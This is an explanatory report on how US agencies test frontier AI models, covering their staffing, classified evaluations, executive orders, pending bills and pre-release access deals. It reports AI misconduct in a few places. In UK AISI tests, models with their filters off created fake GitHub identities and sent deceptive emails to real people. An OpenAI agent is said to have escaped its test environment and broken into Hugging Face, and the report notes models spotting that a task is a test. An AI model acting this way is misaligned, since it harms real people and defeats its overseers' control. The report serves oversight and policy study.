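# Government capacity to supervise frontier AI: staffing, classified evaluation and keeping pace with developers

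## What government testing of frontier AI involves and which US agencies do it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build these models, and people use them to write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Some of their useful abilities are also dangerous. For example, a model that can find and repair flaws in a bank's software could also help a thief find them. Governments test frontier models to measure these dangerous abilities, ideally before the developer releases the model.

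Several US federal agencies test frontier AI, and developers take part voluntarily. The main civilian tester is CAISI, a small center in the Commerce Department. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave the National Security Agency (NSA) a leading role in classified tests of AI models' hacking ability. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.

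### Why officials want their own testers

Developers test their own models and publish some of the results, but officials still know much less than the companies do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, attributes the gap to competition, which leads companies to keep much of what they know about frontier capabilities secret. IFP says the rest tends to circulate among specialists and seldom reaches the agencies. Its main example is the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought a jump in the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs into an impromptu meeting. Weeks after the release, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

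IFP was arguing for a bigger CAISI budget and had reason to stress the disarray, but *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a July 2026 article in the AI policy news site Transformer, also calls the response chaotic. The surprise was probably avoidable, because someone in government could have been tracking how quickly models were improving. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, testified in June 2026 that the new models' abilities were in line with the long-term trend. It cited researchers who, in early 2025, had forecast the next year's scores on a software engineering test and come close.

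Developers also have an interest in the result, since a worrying finding can delay a product. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares AI with cars, for which federal researchers run crash tests, publish the data and set national safety standards. In September 2026, Trump instead asked the leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will monitor them. The comparison is imperfect because a model's score depends heavily on how testers word their prompts, which has no equivalent in a crash test.

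Judging some dangers requires classified knowledge. An answer about weapon design may sound plausible whether it is useless or exactly right, and the people who can tell the difference hold security clearances. Anthropic gave this as its reason for working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear arsenal. NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless.

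The NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on several hundred artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the weapons queries with no false alarms. In real traffic, however, it flagged some people who were only discussing current events during a period of news from the Middle East. *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (Axios, 2024) reported that the NNSA's findings about Claude itself stayed private.

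In some tests, the target itself is classified. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that Mythos had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems during an exercise with US intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*. No company could run that exercise alone or publish its details.

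The case for government testers is weaker outside national security. IFP itself says that industry already excels at measuring general ability, and its staffing plan for CAISSI assigns few people to that work. IFP still wants the center to repeat some of those measurements as an independent check.

### Testing, standards, advice and incident response

Testing is one of the agencies' four jobs, along with writing standards, advising decision-makers and responding to incidents. The four jobs need different people and run at different speeds.

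A test of a new model may have to finish in weeks. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement laboratory. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Standards take longer because they are meant to get many organizations to measure in the same way. In January 2026, CAISI released a draft guide to automated testing for 60 days of public comment, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The voluntary guide covers choosing a test, running it and reporting the result. A later draft covers "uplift", or how much better people perform with a model than without one, and NIST is taking comments on it until February 22, 2027.

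Advice means giving findings to people who can act on them. Some advice is public. On September 8, 2026, for example, the NSA (2026), the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency jointly warned that Chinese companies were copying American models on an industrial scale by training on their outputs. More often, advice is given in a briefing, and the adviser has no say in what follows. When the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models in mid-2026, CAISSI's head had reportedly received a briefing on the technology, and the center seems to have tested the model days earlier. Transformer found little sign that the tests affected the decision.

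Incident response begins once something has gone wrong. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, quoted in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), calls for adding AI failures to the government's existing emergency routines. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish response from information sharing, which is a continuous exchange among companies, researchers and governments, and from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a designated authority. An agency that receives every report on time may still have nobody able to contain the damage. Rehearsals have been modest so far. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour simulation with private companies in 2024.

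### How an evaluation works

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union, published a guide to automated evaluations. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to begin by writing down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure. For example, "hacking ability" could mean knowing facts about security, finding a flaw in source code, or breaking into a running network, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

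A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets testers compare models. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks developed through a partnership with CAISSI, as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported. Evaluators call a benchmark saturated once all the best models score near the top and it no longer separates them. If the questions leak into developers' training data, a high score may reflect memory more than skill, which is a good reason to keep questions private.

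In a hypothetical cyber test, testers build a network of two computers with no connection to the internet. One runs an online shop with a deliberate flaw in its login page, and a protected file on that machine holds a random string of 32 characters. The testers instruct the model to obtain the string, working from the other computer with a command line, a time limit and a fixed amount of computing. The right string scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so a program can mark the results and the testers can repeat the task as often as their resources allow. Forty such tasks, from easy to very hard, would make a small benchmark.

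Suppose the model succeeds in 2 attempts out of 10, a success rate of 20%. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each of ten attempts independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. An official who hears only the 20% figure will underestimate the risk. Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. Using a standard 95% confidence interval, a result of 2 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 51%.

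The result also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability through prompts, tools, agent software and computing time. With clearer instructions, a program for inspecting web traffic and twice the time, the same model might succeed in 6 attempts out of 10. NAAIMES warns that too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, while too much tuning on the same tasks produces a score that holds only for those tasks. A person also has to read the records. If a tester left a copy of the secret string in a log file, for example, the model could score 1 without breaking into anything. IFP describes evaluators reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

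Released models also have safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests and filters that block certain answers. In the invented test, a public version might refuse to attack the shop and score 0. That score would not show whether the model could carry out the attack if someone got around its refusals. Testers therefore ask for a safeguards-reduced model, a version with its refusals and filters weakened or removed. Developers frequently supply CAISI with such versions, according to NIST. A thorough evaluation uses the reduced version to measure the model's ability and the public version to measure how well the safeguards hold.

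Pre-deployment testing happens before the developer releases a model, so the developer can still add a safeguard, limit who gets the model or delay its release. Testing continues after release, partly because users find new ways to get more out of a model.

### The US agencies

CAISSI is a research unit with offices in Washington and San Francisco that reports directly to the director of NIST. It is the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its official role as leading the unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. CAISSI also assesses foreign models, including China's DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, whose experts from other agencies comment on its evaluations and sometimes join them. Transformer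 reports that nobody is legally required to listen to the center, and that it has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington on a budget far below that of its British counterpart.

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams:

- Cyber measures how well models find software flaws, write programs that exploit them and automate the work around an attack. Some of its tests run automatically and others involve people.
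- Chem/Bio builds and runs tests of chemical and biological ability, including the design of biological molecules.
- Agent Security attacks AI agents, meaning models that act through software tools, to see whether an outsider can hijack them or talk them out of their safeguards.
- Frontier Assessment tracks the general abilities of American and foreign models, works with developers on pre-deployment tests and writes the briefings for officials.
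- Applied Systems studies models in real workplaces, and also checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to.
- Partnerships manages the agreements with developers and works on guidelines and voluntary standards.

The NSA opened its AI Security Center in 2023 to work with industry on protecting AI systems. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security directed the Center to build fast classified tests of models' hacking ability. President Trump replaced that memorandum in June 2026 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026). An executive order from the same month has the NSA's director decide which models count as dangerous enough for special handling, but does not mention the Center (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

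The NSA uses frontier models as well as evaluating them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency was using Mythos experimentally, both to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The NSA therefore has reason to want a model that it rates as a serious hacking risk.

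The NNSA contributes nuclear knowledge and staff with the clearances to use it. Its work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a US agency using classified information to test a frontier model.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, can order civilian agencies to fix their systems and helps hospitals, utilities and local governments defend theirs. It needs the results of frontier testing more than it produces them, which is why its lack of access to Mythos mattered.

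The Treasury's concern is the banks, which depend on software that a capable model could attack. The June order put it in charge of forming a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate the search for software flaws and the release of fixes.

### How CAISSI got its name

The Biden administration founded the center in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, and shifted its mandate toward national security risks and foreign AI. Slides that NIST (2026) presented in March list five focus areas. Two are about spreading the use of AI, at home and abroad, and a third is about competition with China. The center kept testing frontier models after the change, according to two people who described its work to Transformer.

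Its leadership has been less steady. In April 2026 the White House removed its new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST was still filling in as director in November.

The third name followed a September 29, 2026 order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). In it, Trump told executive agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, in their letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. By the next day, CAISI's careers page used the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

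Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability. Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order takes its definition from the existing law on artificial intelligence. An "SI system" on a CAISSI page is therefore an AI system. Agencies have applied the change unevenly, and Giella found both terms on State and Energy Department pages in December. NIST's older announcements still use CAISI, so a search under the new name will miss much of what the center has published.

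## Dividing the work among agencies

Congress has never written CAISSI's job into law. Presidents have assigned the testing of frontier AI through memoranda, plans and executive orders, any of which a successor can cancel without Congress. President Trump rescinded President Biden's main AI order, issued in October 2023, on his first day back in office, according to *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The order Trump signed in June 2026 contained some of the same tasks.

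### The 2024 memorandum and the AI Action Plan

Biden's national security memorandum of October 24, 2024 divided the tests mainly by whether they required classified information. The Commerce Department, through the center now called CAISI, was the developers' main point of contact and led the unclassified tests, which covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and how far models could act on their own. The NSA took the classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department took all tests for nuclear risks, classified or unclassified. The NSA and the Energy Department each had 120 days to develop a way to test models quickly, and the center had 180 days to test at least two models before their release.

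This arrangement gave most tests to agencies that already had the relevant knowledge. US law treats nuclear weapon design as secret by default, and the Energy Department keeps those secrets. NSA staff break into foreign networks, so they can judge whether a model's attack would work on a real target. Commerce has less classified knowledge to contribute, but a company may be more willing to give an unreleased model to its measurement laboratory than to an intelligence agency.

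Chemical and biological weapons fit this division badly, because much of the science is public but some of the details most useful to a weapon-maker are not. The memorandum left classified testing in that field to a roadmap that Energy, Homeland Security and the center were to write together. Splitting the tests also meant a developer could hear from several agencies about one model. To limit this, the memorandum assigned the center to tell developers about dangerous findings, whichever agency made them.

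The AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave the center a much longer list of seventeen tasks. The center leads some of them. It evaluates frontier models for national security risks together with their developers, checks Chinese models for censorship and propaganda, looks for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems that American companies might adopt, and brings federal agencies and researchers together at least twice a year to compare testing methods. On other tasks it supports larger agencies. It helps the Pentagon's research arm with a program on understanding and controlling models, and the intelligence agencies with their own standard for trustworthy AI.

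The plan kept the center as the government's general-purpose evaluator and left cyber and weapons work to the agencies with that expertise. But it set no deadlines and provided no dedicated funding for the center's tasks, and a small staff cannot work on seventeen at once. The tasks also mix tests of American models with research, standards and advice to other agencies, so the center could be busy carrying out the plan and still do little frontier testing.

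### Executive Order 14409, task by task

The June 2026 order is mostly about hacking. It defines a "covered frontier model" as one whose cyber abilities pass a classified threshold. Participating developers let the government examine such a model before they give it to other trusted partners, which are organizations chosen for early access, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any reading that would require a license or permit for new models.

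The text in the Federal Register contains nine assignments. The table uses the due dates that the Congressional Research Service calculated, all in 2026. July 2 was 30 days after the signing, and August 1 was 60 days after. The National Cyber Director runs the White House office for cyber policy.

| Task | In charge | Consulted or coordinating | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to defending national security systems, such as intelligence and military networks | Committee on National Security Systems | None named | July 2 |
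| Give priority to defending the Defense Department's information systems | Secretary of Defense (the order uses the title Secretary of War) | None named | July 2 |
| Issue binding security directives to civilian agencies, expand AI-enabled defenses, and help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get security tools | Homeland Security, through CISA | White House budget office, national security adviser, National Cyber Director | July 2 |
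| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA | July 2 |
| Look for existing grant money for AI that detects software flaws | White House budget office | National Cyber Director, CISA | July 2 |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force | Office of Personnel Management | None named | August 1 |
| Develop a classified benchmarking process and a threshold for covered models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
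| Design a voluntary framework for examining covered models and choosing trusted partners | Treasury, NSA and CISA | National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, NIST | August 1 |
| Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None named | No date |

The first five tasks concern defense, and most of them go to whichever agency already runs the networks or controls the money involved. CISA, for example, already has the power to issue directives. The two testing tasks are more difficult because three agencies share the lead and only one of them, the NSA, specializes in breaking into computers.

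The NSA's director alone determines which models count as covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Defense Department officials. NIST is not on that list, although it is on the longer one for designing the process. The order never names CAISI, the civilian center within NIST, so the center can contribute only through its parent agency and has no assured part in the final decision.

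This division is defensible because the threshold depends on secret knowledge of what attackers can do and which American systems they could reach, which the NSA has. CISA knows how exposed civilian agencies and utilities are. But the 2024 memorandum had asked the NSA to build its classified tests in coordination with the center, which deals with developers every week and knows how a badly run test can understate a model's ability. Under the new order, the NSA may still call on CAISI but is not required to.

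The Congressional Research Service concluded in July that the order left technical roles and resources unclear, and gave the benchmarking process as an example. Its own list of tasks puts the NSA in the lead on benchmarking, without mentioning Treasury or NIST, and puts Treasury in the lead on the voluntary framework. The order itself gives both tasks to Treasury, the NSA and CISA together. The agencies may well have settled on the division that the service describes, but developers could not tell from the order which agency to contact.

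Funding is just as uncertain, since the order relies on money Congress has already approved. The researchers ask how agencies will pay for the clearinghouse and for the security tools promised to states and local authorities.

### The Treasury clearinghouse

Capable models can produce more reports of software flaws than the software's maintainers can handle. Suppose a bank, a hospital supplier and an AI company all scan the same widely used file-compression program. They might send its two volunteer maintainers three reports of the same flaw while nobody checks a related program. Or one of the three might publish a fix that reveals the flaw to attackers before the other two have installed it.

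The clearinghouse has to prevent both. Under the order, it divides the scanning among participants and confirms that reported flaws are real. It then ranks the repairs and coordinates the release of patches. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, and the clearinghouse can also search for flaws itself.

Treasury is a surprising choice to run this, because CISA already coordinates the disclosure of software flaws across many industries. But Treasury has close ties to the banks, which can afford to help, and it had influence at the right time. Transformer reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the White House's first discussions of Anthropic's Mythos model and later pressed Commerce to work with the company on reopening access.

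A finance ministry would still need to borrow staff who can tell a serious flaw from a harmless one. According to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Treasury did not specifically ask for clearinghouse money in its 2027 budget request, though the request may simply predate the clearinghouse. CRS also points out that federal systems become targets when they gather sensitive details of models and cyber threats in one place. Attackers would have reason to steal a list of unpatched flaws in the nation's banking software, for example.

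### NSPM-11 and the Super Intelligence Force

On June 5, three days after the order, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. The new memorandum is mainly about using AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it says national security agencies should work with industry to give their staff the most advanced models, and should ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) also describes a push for closer partnerships with AI companies and for protecting their models and data centers from foreign adversaries.

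The memorandum assigns that protection to the Secretaries of Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA, who acts through the agency's AI Security Center. They consult the president's science adviser. Their help to companies could include joint testing, shared intelligence and technical support. The Commerce Department is not on this list, so a developer could test its data center's security with one group of agencies and its model's abilities with another.

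The agencies on the list also want to use the models. This gives them practical experience that outside testers lack and a strong reason to find faults before they depend on the models, but it may also make them impatient with tests that delay delivery.

In October Trump added another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal work on AI and reach out to companies, consumers, religious organizations and others, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton...* (2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. The other members named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management.

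None of the force's named members comes from Commerce or CISA. Kupor's agency could help with hiring, and Michael's department has technical staff, but the force's announced job is to coordinate, and it has no testing laboratory of its own. Its main advantage over CAISSI is its direct access to the president.

Clayton also became interim National Cyber Director in November. After Sean Cairncross left the post, Trump first named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, as acting director. About a week later he decided to nominate her for the permanent job, and Clayton took over in the meantime, according to *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026). *Trump's top intelligence official is also taking charge of cyber policy* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) also describes the arrangement as temporary.

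While this arrangement lasts, it changes how the June order works. The order does not mention the Director of National Intelligence, but it gives the National Cyber Director a part in five of its nine tasks and in the NSA's decision on covered models. Clayton now fills that role, and as intelligence director he also oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. One person holding several posts can settle a dispute between offices quickly. However, consultation is supposed to bring in a second opinion, and here that opinion comes from an official who already speaks for the intelligence agencies. If the Senate confirms Davies, different people will hold the two posts again.

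### Where the evaluator should sit

The debate over which agency should house CAISSI is partly about why officials ignored it in 2026. Commerce formally decided to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and CAISSI is part of Commerce, so the center was formally in the right department. Transformer describes the real decision as a contest among people with influence over the president, including Wiles, Bessent and the former AI adviser David Sacks. The center also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

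NIST's main advantage as a home for AI testing is its neutrality. It specializes in measurement and has no power to punish AI companies, so developers can cooperate with it more easily and others can more easily trust its results. Its laboratories also turn testing methods into published standards. Its weakness is limited access to secrets, because other departments hold the most sensitive knowledge of weapons and hacking. NIST can narrow that gap by borrowing experts and running joint tests, if those departments cooperate.

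Commerce's mission is harder to work around, because the department exists to promote economic growth and a warning about an American model could reduce an American company's sales. In May 2026, Commerce removed details of testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation. In June, the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments. Transformer does not show that concern for sales motivated either step, but both show that the center has little control over its own work.

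Moving CAISSI out of NIST to another part of Commerce would leave that conflict in place, but it could raise the evaluator's rank. CAISSI's head reports to NIST's director, who is an under secretary, so a separate AI office with its own under secretary would have one fewer layer above it. Such an office would also be easier to turn into a regulator, which might make developers more careful about what they volunteer.

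The Energy Department is the best equipped to handle classified information. It has nuclear weapons experts, laboratories built for classified work and, as Transformer notes, a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. That agreement would help it run tests, but also makes it a business partner of the companies it would be testing. Some members of the House Science Committee have also considered the Defense Department, for its knowledge of military uses, and the State Department, for its diplomatic experience. The Defense Department has a conflict of interest too, because it wants the strongest models for its own operations. Civilian developers and foreign governments might also doubt that a military tester was measuring danger to the public rather than usefulness in war.

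An independent agency, outside any department, would avoid both the sales conflict and the customer conflict. With a fixed term for its director and its own budget line, it could be the most stable choice. But Congress would have to create it, and the agency would have to build its own security, legal and hiring offices before it could test much. It would also start outside the departments where officials make decisions about AI. None of the proposals now before Congress would create such an agency.

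An evaluator's stability depends more on its legal basis than on which department houses it. The White House could have dismissed Collin Burns, who directed CAISSI for four days, just as quickly from a post at Energy or Defense. Moving CAISSI would take up staff time while AI is progressing rapidly, and it would not make anyone read the results of its evaluations. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a guaranteed place in White House discussions would probably help CAISSI more than a move to another department.

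### What the bills would change

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would leave the evaluation center inside NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would guarantee the center's director a place in any interagency discussion of AI policy that the president's office convenes. It would also let the director send assessments to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security decisions, without going through Commerce. Officials would not have to follow the center's advice, but they could no longer leave it out of these discussions by accident.

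The bill was written before CAISI was renamed CAISSI in September, and it would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The center could run both classified and unclassified evaluations under voluntary agreements. That would blur the 2024 split, although the director would have to consult Energy, Defense, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The center would have 180 days to publish a definition of the AI systems it covers. This category differs from the order's covered frontier models and includes economic security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as hacking.

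To protect neutrality, the bill denies the director any regulatory power. No government could use information a company shares under the bill to regulate the related activity, and the center could not publish it without the company's consent. These terms should make developers more willing to share, but they would also keep some alarming information from regulators who might need it.

Under the committee's text, the Secretary of Commerce "may" study moving the center out of NIST but does not have to, although Transformer describes the bill as calling for the study. The options would be to move the center to another Commerce agency or to create a new one within the department. The bill would give the center's director no fixed term and no safeguard against dismissal, so it would not have protected Burns. The section would also expire five years after enactment.

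Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a larger change in their June discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Large developers would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and hire a licensed private auditor to check it, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). CAISSI's director would license and oversee these auditors, which the draft calls independent verification organizations. The auditors would get access to company materials and report to the center, according to a summary by the bill's sponsors quoted in Cybersecurity Dive.

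This would turn CAISSI from a tester into something close to a regulator. According to Transformer, the draft would move it out of NIST but keep it in Commerce, and would not require developers to carry out their auditors' recommendations. The draft lost the support of most Democrats because it would also set aside many state AI laws. Obernolte and Trahan then began to advance parts of it separately.

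The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives the licensing job to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security rather than to CAISSI's director. Its auditing rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. An applicant for a license would submit its testing methods and its staff's qualifications, and show that it is independent of the AI industry. The under secretary would approve the applicant only after finding its plan adequate.

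The auditor would have good reason to report problems. It could lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to carry too much risk, but it would have a defense if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. The Secretary of Commerce could also issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50.

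King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to writing technical standards into law, because auditors can change their methods as models change. The approach would also draw on private experts whom the government struggles to hire. The Commerce Department would still need its own experts to judge whether an auditor's tests were any good, and auditors would still need the NSA or the Energy Department for any work that depended on classified information.

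The Senate's proposal, S. 3952, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, is the most modest. It would establish the center within NIST to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI. Senators Young, Cantwell, Blackburn and Hickenlooper, two from each party, introduced it in February. The center's seventeen functions would range from organizing adversarial tests to listing high-priority occupations for training. A permanent home and cross-party sponsors would help with stability, but having so many functions could pull staff away from work on frontier models, as the Action Plan's taskings could.

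The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 unanimously on June 25 after putting off disputes over its funding and a cap on expert hires, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no later step. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. S. 3952 went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

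The November midterms leave little time to pass any of these bills before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any that have not passed, though they may have more allies by then. Twenty-six House members, seven of them Republicans, launched an AI safety caucus on November 19 that plans to promote bipartisan bills (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its founders cited a July incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

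## Securing access to models before release

No law requires developers to let US officials test an unreleased model, so testers get whatever access the developers agree to give. That can range from a login before public release to a copy of the model, along with the company's records and time with the people who built it.

### What each kind of access reveals

The simplest kind of access is ordinary queries, where testers send the model questions and tasks through a login or a programming interface, as customers do. This is enough to run most benchmarks and to measure what a member of the public could do with the model. But finding the setup that gets the best performance from a model takes experiments, as IFP notes, and a usage cap that would hardly affect a customer could cut them short. Ordinary queries also leave testers unsure whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or the model's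 safeguards. The developer can usually record the questions, so this method is unsuitable for secret ones.

Testing a version with reduced safeguards removes much of the doubt about refusals. The developer can switch off the filters around the model, supply a version it never trained to refuse, or do both. Testers need to know which it has done, because a model without filters may still refuse.

These versions need close watching. In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran hacking tests with key safety filters off and deliberately gave the models internet access. Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where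 programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI traced the actions to a few connected behaviors but does not fully understand why the models acted on real systems. It is now building tighter network controls and live monitoring.

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full text helps testers work out why a model failed. It may also contain a remark that the task looks like a test, which gives testers reason to doubt that the model would behave the same way elsewhere. However, the written reasoning is an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer, so finding nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence of safety.

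Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Testers can use it to measure how little training it takes to stop the model refusing harmful requests. If a hundred examples are enough, a thief who has copied the model could soon remove its safeguards. Fine-tuning can also reveal an ability that prompts miss, for example when a model understands a software flaw but handles the hacking tools clumsily. Testers have to keep the extra training light, or they may teach the model something it could not do before. A developer can let testers fine-tune a model on the developer's own servers without handing it over.

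The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. With a copy, testers could ask secret questions on government computers, alter the model freely and study its internal activity. But they would need a large cluster of specialized chips and engineers to run it. If the copy leaked, a rival or a foreign intelligence service would get the developer's main product for nothing. As a compromise, testers could run their own programs on the weights inside the developer's data center.

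Documents and staff interviews can cover things that tests cannot, such as what the company trained the model on and whether it is already using a stronger one internally. The Congressional Research Service expects companies that join the federal review to face more probing questions about a model's design, its training data and the results of the company's own simulated attacks. Government testers can also use company records to check their own results. If the company's engineers got the model to complete a task in 6 attempts out of 10 and the government's testers managed only 2, the testers probably need a better setup. Because the company has an interest in what it discloses, testers should confirm the important claims themselves.

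### The agreements with five developers

CAISI made its first agreements with developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service quotes a term that gives NIST access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release". The term does not specify the kind of access, so a company could satisfy it with an ordinary login. The agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover the other frontier developers. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

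On May 5, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to hand over new models before deployment so that government scientists could test them for security flaws.

The announcement disappeared from the Commerce Department's website within a week. Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, found that the link led to an error page on May 11 and later to CAISSI's site. CAISSI's staff were told to take the page down but not why, according to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*.

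Deleting the web page did not cancel any agreement, and developers kept cooperating over the summer. OpenAI worked closely with the government before releasing GPT-5.6 on July 9. Google said on July 21 that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Still, the deletion reflected badly on CAISI, which needs developers to believe it can keep its agreements.

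### The 30-day review window

Executive Order 14409 offers another route for models with strong hacking ability. According to the Federal Register text, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and can help choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public launch. If a company planned to give a model to its partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1, the government's access would begin no earlier than August 2. That is 60 days before the public launch, but officials would have the model to themselves only until September 1. The order sets no minimum, so the company could offer just one week.

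An earlier, much more demanding draft would have had developers share their models at least 90 days before public release (July 3 in the example), according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026). Trump called off the signing on May 21, saying the order might weaken America's lead in AI. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) links his decision to industry complaints about overregulation. The Next Web reports that the abandoned draft would also have given CAISI a formal mandate, which the signed order does not provide.

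The order sets out protections for what companies share, covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of a dishonest insider. It also limits how officials may use and disclose the material. The limits on use matter because the NSA and the military want frontier models for their own operations. But the order states that nobody can enforce it in court against the government, so a company that wants compensation for a leak would have to negotiate that in a contract or rely on existing law.

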